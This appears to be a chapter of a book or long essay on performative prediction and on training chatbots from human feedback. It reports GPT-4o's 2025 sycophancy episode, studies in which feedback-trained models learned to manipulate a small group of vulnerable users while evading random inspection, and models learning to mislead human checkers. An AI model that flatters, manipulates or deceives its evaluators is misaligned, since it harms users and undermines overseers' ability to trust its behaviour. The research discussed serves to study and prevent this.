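The most precise work on the problem came from people who were not trying to revive cybernetics. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt published a theory of what they called performative prediction, prediction that changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to Oskar Morgenstern, the economist whom Wiener named as an adviser to the Macy group. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Herbert Simon, soon to be one of the founders of AI, answered him in 1954, as did the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani at about the same time. They showed that some forecast will come true even after it is published, as long as a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome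 jump.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. The site displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose that the average time in minutes is 10 plus half the prediction. The 10 reflects the quality of the video, and the half is the site's own influence. A new video starts with a prediction of 0, and people watch for 10 minutes. The site retrains its model on that figure and predicts 10, and people watch for 15. It then predicts 15, and they watch for 17.5. The figures approach 20, the one prediction that comes true. (Apart from the numbers, this is von Foerster's rule of halving and adding.)

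The site's influence may be greater than a half, or it may work in the opposite direction. Traffic forecasts, for example, can make themselves wrong, because drivers crowd onto a road that an app shows as clear. In each row of this table, the influence is the number that multiplies the prediction before the site adds 10.

| Influence | Outcome in successive rounds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
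| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at 6⅔ |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Keeps growing |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows faster and faster |

Retraining settles from any starting point only if the influence is between −1 and 1. For models with many adjustable numbers, Perdomo and his colleagues proved a similar condition, that retraining converges to a single point if sensitivity times smoothness is less than curvature. Sensitivity is how much the data shift when the model changes slightly. Smoothness is how strongly a change in the data can alter the direction in which the model should move. Curvature is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If the three are 0.5, 2 and 4, each round reduces the distance to the convergence point by at least three quarters.

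Hardt also shows how a site can estimate its own influence, a question that Mead and Wiener left open. In the example, the outcome rises by 5 and then by 2.5, so the site's influence is 2.5 divided by 5, or one half. Subtracting half of the earlier 10 from the 15 leaves 10 for the video itself. The stable point is 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20, so the engineers can go straight to 20 after two retrainings.

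But this works only if nothing else changes. If a public holiday adds two minutes to the last figure, making the series 10, 15 and 19.5, the same arithmetic gives an influence of 0.9 and a stable point of 60. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when conditions vary over time, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out a model in which the data change with seasons, policies and markets as well as with the predictions. Wiener's complaint about short runs of statistics applies here too. A video site can deal with the problem more easily than an economist can, because it can retrain every week and has millions of viewers.

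When the site's influence is too strong, Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. In the last row of the table, where the influence is 1.5, a penalty that divides every new prediction by 4 would give predictions of 2.5, 3.4 and 3.8, which would settle at 4. People would then watch for 16 minutes, far longer than predicted. But the prediction for a video of twice the quality would settle at 8, so the site would still rank the two correctly. The penalty is a procedure for limiting an observer's own influence, which Bateson's advice about restraint did not supply.

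### A stable answer that leaves patients ill

The theory works less well when people act on a cut-off. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk of an illness is 50 per cent or more, and treatment lowers the true risk from 70 to 30 per cent. If the model predicts 70, the doctors treat everybody, 30 per cent fall ill, and the retrained model predicts 30. The doctors then treat nobody, 70 per cent fall ill, and the next model predicts 70, so no single prediction comes true.

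*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proposes choosing among several models at random to avoid this problem. The hospital could give a random half of its patients a prediction of 50 per cent and the other half a prediction just below 50. Doctors would treat only the first half. About 30 per cent of the treated patients and 70 per cent of the untreated ones would fall ill, or 50 per cent overall, so no fixed prediction would fit the records noticeably better. Retraining would therefore give the hospital no reason to change its models.

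Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of releases this takes. Their procedure finds a stable mixture without the usual assumption that models influence people only weakly and smoothly, which they call "patently false in practice". They note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Leaving aside constant factors, a method whose releases grow with the square of the desired precision needs 10,000 of them to reach one part in 100, while the new procedure would need about 46 for a model with ten adjustable numbers. But the number of releases grows with the size of the model, and the proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped error. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers and no such error, so the result does not yet help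 the people who build chatbots.

The stable mixture is also bad for patients. The hospital leaves half of them untreated, and 50 per cent of all patients fall ill. A model that predicted a 70 per cent risk of illness for every patient would be wrong about all of them, but the doctors would treat everybody and only 30 per cent would fall ill. Stability means only that the records give the developers no reason to change their model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, where nothing that people hear challenges what they believe.

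Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also show that a platform can reduce its errors either by learning more about people as they are or by steering them into becoming easier to predict. Suppose a news site's error is 8 on today's readers. It releases a new model, the readers settle into narrower habits, and the error falls to 5. The site knows no more about its readers than before, and von Foerster would have said that it had made them more trivial. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can move people in this way, and they suggest that regulators could use the idea in competition cases.

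Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, and illustrate their results with data on job training. If an employment office assigns a training course to everyone it expects to stay unemployed, and most of them find work, it cannot tell from its records whether the forecast was wrong or the course helped.

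Performative prediction has stated inputs and repeatable steps, and any developer can check the result by retraining the model and seeing whether it stays the same. It also places the observer inside the system. This is strong evidence against the explanation that second-order ideas were too vague to make into engineering. Von Foerster published a suitable equation in 1976 but did not apply it to forecasting. Simon and the two economists had already reasoned about forecasts in a similar way in 1954, and the retraining methods came from computer scientists. The procedure includes no view about human good. It serves whichever goal the developer writes into the measure of error, which in the video example is to predict how long people will watch.

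### Thumbs up

Companies that make chatbots train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats repeated rounds of this training as a case of performative prediction, because each new reward model scores answers that the last one helped to shape. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the chatbot's new answers would leave it unchanged. The theory gives conditions under which repeated training reaches a stable model quickly, but real training is not guaranteed to meet them.

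An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed a risk of training on ratings from the public. On 25 April OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, and users soon noticed that it had become excessively flattering. It also endorsed people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

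OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, without a specific test for flattery. The feedback loop worked as designed, giving people more of what they approved of. Stafford Beer's meters for Chilean citizens had the same weakness in principle.

OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery was obvious to almost everyone. Since 2024, researchers have had reason to expect subtler cases. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users gave good ratings to harmful answers that pleased them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were like this, the models learned to recognise and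 manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

A small calculation shows why training produces this strategy. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve of honest answers 70 per cent of the time and dislike flattery. The other two approve of honest answers half the time and of flattery 95 per cent of the time. A model that is honest with everyone earns approval 69.6 per cent of the time. A model that flatters only those two earns 70.5 per cent, so training favours flattering them. The company sees a slightly better score, and an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user and so finding nothing wrong. Williams and his colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering out bad conversations with another model. Both helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

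Real people can also be influenced when they are trying to be accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to check a model's answers under time pressure, before and after the model was trained on human approval. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers as correct, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Training had made people worse at the checking used to measure the system's success.

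Francis Heylighen, who had long doubted that cybernetics ever split in two, applies Maturana and Varela's theory of self-making to AI in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that organisms have goals because they must keep themselves alive, and that language models have no goals of their own because they need not do so. He thinks the real task is to ensure that the models apply the human values they have learned from text, but he gives no procedure for doing so. The experiments with simulated users also make his argument less reassuring than he intends, because training on ratings was enough to produce harmful behavior without any urge to dominate. His discussion of Ashby is more helpful. Ashby held that reaching a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within limits, and training that pushes a single rating as high as possible does nearly the opposite.

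### Counting outcomes instead of buttons

Some researchers have tried to give an assistant a better target than approval, and one candidate closely resembles von Foerster's rule about increasing the number of choices. In 2005 the artificial life researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the greatest amount of information its actions can carry into what it later senses. When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

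The household's thermostat shows how this improves on counting choices. If each of the dial's 11 settings produces a different temperature, the measure is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A dial marked in tenths has 101 settings, which would give 6.7 bits if the boiler were that exact. If the temperature drifts by up to half a degree either way, neighbouring settings on the finer dial produce much the same temperature, and the figure stays at about 3.5 bits. If the boiler is broken, the figure is zero however many settings the dial has, because the measure counts only what people can bring about.

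Vivek Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), trained assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next, without guessing what the person wanted. They tested the method with simulated partners, including in a cooperative cooking game. Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their assistant writes the code it can predict with confidence and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. For example, if a programmer starts a function that sorts a list of customers, the assistant can fill in the routine lines but should let her choose whether to sort by name or date.

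Ellis and his colleagues trained the assistant on existing text, without asking anyone for ratings. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them. The procedure has stated inputs and steps, was tested on people, and serves a purpose that von Foerster would have recognised. It is probably machine learning's best counterexample to the 2020 claim, though a small one, and it descends from Shannon's theory of information rather than von Foerster's theory of the observer.

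The goal of empowering people also has some of the faults of von Foerster's rule. Somebody must decide whose empowerment counts and how far ahead to look. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues put an assistant into simulated rooms with two people and trained it to empower one of them. In some of the rooms, the other person lost influence. Training the assistant to consider both people reduced the problem but left the person it was assisting somewhat worse off.

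### Who writes the aim

*Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026, has authors at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Laukkonen and colleagues say AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. They want AI systems that also help people and ecosystems flourish. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, certain goods such as friendship, or developing one's abilities. The researchers decline to choose among these views, and say users and communities should decide for themselves what a system promotes.

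They recognise the trap that Mead described in 1942. An AI system that pushes people towards its maker's idea of a good life is paternalistic, and they warn about hidden values that a company presents as kindness. They also see that asking people what they prefer is not enough, since people may prefer flattery to the truth or a quick answer to understanding. They propose a system that a person has authorised to hold her to her own longer-term goals.

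Such a system would have to judge which of a person's wishes is the real one. Suppose a man asks his chatbot in January to discourage him from using it instead of seeing his friends, but in March he wants to talk to it every evening. He may be breaking his resolution, or his friends may have moved away. The tenants who agreed on one temperature in October and wanted another in March had the same difficulty, but they could discuss it at a meeting, while the chatbot has to respond that evening.

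Laukkonen and colleagues propose more definite measures. They want researchers to follow users over long periods and record their independence, skills and loneliness. For quicker results, they suggest judging an assistant by whether it helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone. Suppose one pupil does ten equations with a chatbot that supplies the answers, gets all ten right, and solves three by herself a week later. Another uses a chatbot that gives hints, gets eight right, and solves seven alone a week later. The first pupil might well rate her chatbot higher, although the second did better on the later test. Any school could run this comparison. Laukkonen and colleagues say that existing tests of flourishing mostly assess a model's single answers, and they do not claim to have a full solution. Their paper sets out a research programme, with the beginnings of several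 procedures.

Anthropic has gone further in putting such aims into a product. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how it wants them to behave, which it uses in training. Anthropic writes there that Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it when this does not serve them. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and show some concern for whether they have other people to turn to.

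These instructions are sensible, and a model can act on them, which it could not do with von Foerster's rule. They are also used in a working training process, so they are more than vocabulary. But nobody can tell during a conversation whether the model meets the standard, since it has to guess what the user would think later. Anthropic also wrote the document, as Action Technologies wrote the menu in The Coordinator. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a variant of the method in which members of the public deliberate on the principles, which gives more people a say in the wording.

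The constitution includes no test of whether a model succeeds in serving users' well-being, though a company could add one. It could train two versions of a model, one with the passages on well-being and one without, and randomly assign volunteers to use one or the other. After six months, it could ask the volunteers whether they were glad of the way they had relied on the model, and test what they could still do without it. Because the model would have helped to change how the volunteers judged, the company would also need to ask people who had used neither version. Companies now replace their models so often that both versions would probably be out of date by the time the results came in.
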